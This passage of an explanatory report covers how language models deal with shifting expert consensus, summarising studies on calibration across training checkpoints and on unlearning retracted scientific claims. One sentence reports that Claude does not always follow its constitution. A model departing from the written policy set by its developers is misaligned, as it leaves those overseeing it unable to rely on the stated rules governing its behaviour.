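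OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the Spec that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A model needs some standard for deciding that a premise such as "vaccines cause autism" is false, so the same choice of target arises. In 2026, the CDC's page and the medical evidence would have supplied different standards.

A written policy also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic's internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, told a Harvard audience that Claude does not always follow its constitution, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). A developer who adopts an evidence-first policy still has to test the model on claims where official bodies and the evidence disagree.

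### Why new facts may not change confidence

After choosing a new target, a team might expect training on recent documents to update the model's confidence as well. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, September 2026) tested a simpler form of this expectation, which is that a measure of a model's confidence stays accurate as the model's knowledge changes, even if no one corrects the measure again.

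They used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) from three open models. For each pair of checkpoints, they collected the questions that only one answered correctly and called this a contrast set. A method that relies only on how hard a question looks will fail on these questions, because the question is the same for both checkpoints. To do well, a method has to respond to what each checkpoint has learned.

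The table shows results for one of the models, Marin 8B, on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The scores are AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Source of the confidence | All questions | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (how likely the model is to generate the answer) | 0.886 | 0.760 |
| Training on earlier checkpoints only | 0.834 | 0.759 |
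| Oracle (training on the tested checkpoints themselves) | 0.890 | 0.825 |
| Always trusting the later checkpoint more | 0.549 | 0.735 |

On all questions, self-consistency almost matched the oracle, which shows roughly what is achievable. On the contrast set, it fell well behind the oracle and did only slightly better than always trusting the later checkpoint. That second comparison is a little unfair to self-consistency, because later checkpoints usually know more. When Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to questions the model had learned and those it had forgotten, self-consistency assigned the correct answer higher confidence about 67% of the time, compared with 73% for the oracle.

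A retrained model can look well calibrated on a general test even if its confidence has not changed at all. In another test, the researchers reused an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for later checkpoints. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, these old confidence scores still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.85 across all questions, because most of what a model knows stays the same between checkpoints. On the contrast sets, their AUROC was exactly 0.5.

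Training on several checkpoints at once is meant to make a method rely less on the quirks of one version of a model. It helped, but unevenly. On TriviaQA, training on several earlier checkpoints instead of one raised Marin 8B's contrast-set score from 0.64 to 0.81 but hardly changed the scores for the two Olmo 3 models (0.750 to 0.748, and 0.673 to 0.688). Even the oracle improved slightly, by 0.003 to 0.017, when it learned from all the tested checkpoints together.

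These experiments used quiz questions with one right answer, and much of the oracle's advantage disappeared on biomedical questions. Confidence in contested claims can also lag because developers often train a model on general text first and teach it to state confidence later. If they update the text but reuse the old calibration targets, the new model may describe the latest mask trials and still answer with 20% confidence. The team has to replace the targets as well as the documents, then separately test the claims on which consensus has shifted.

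### Removing a superseded claim

Developers have also tried to make models forget claims. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested this on claims from computer science papers, medical papers and papers that journals retracted after 2024. For each claim, they wrote two sets of questions with different phrasings. They trained a model to forget the answers to one set, then checked whether it had also forgotten the answers to the other. If it still answered the second set correctly, it had retained the claim and unlearned only the phrasing of the first set.

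In most cases, forgetting was largely limited to the phrasings used in training. One common method lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while training the model to keep its answers to other questions. On the retracted papers, it cut Olmo 3 7B's share of exactly correct answers from 88% to 45% on the questions used in training, but only from 85% to 78% on a second set with different phrasings. Training on the second set instead made forgetting spread further, and exactly correct answers to the first set fell from 88% to 55%.

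A different method made Llama 3 8B forget both sets but did much more damage. After the model was trained on the first set, its rate of exact answers fell from 85% to 33% on that set and from 76% to 13% on the other. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 65% to 51%, and it correctly answered fewer questions about related, unretracted papers.

Unlearning is a poor fit for most shifts in expert consensus. If support for a claim falls from 90% to 60%, the model should retain the claim but assign it less confidence. It also needs the old position to explain why advice changed, since a user might ask, for example, about mask guidance in early 2020. Unlearning makes more sense for a fabricated result, although even then a model that retains information about the retraction can warn a user who has just read the original paper.

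The results suggest that, in ordinary retraining, a developer should train on several wordings of each claim on which expert consensus has shifted, and test on wordings held out of training. If a model can forget a claim in one phrasing and still repeat it in another, it may also learn a new confidence for one phrasing and keep the old one for others.
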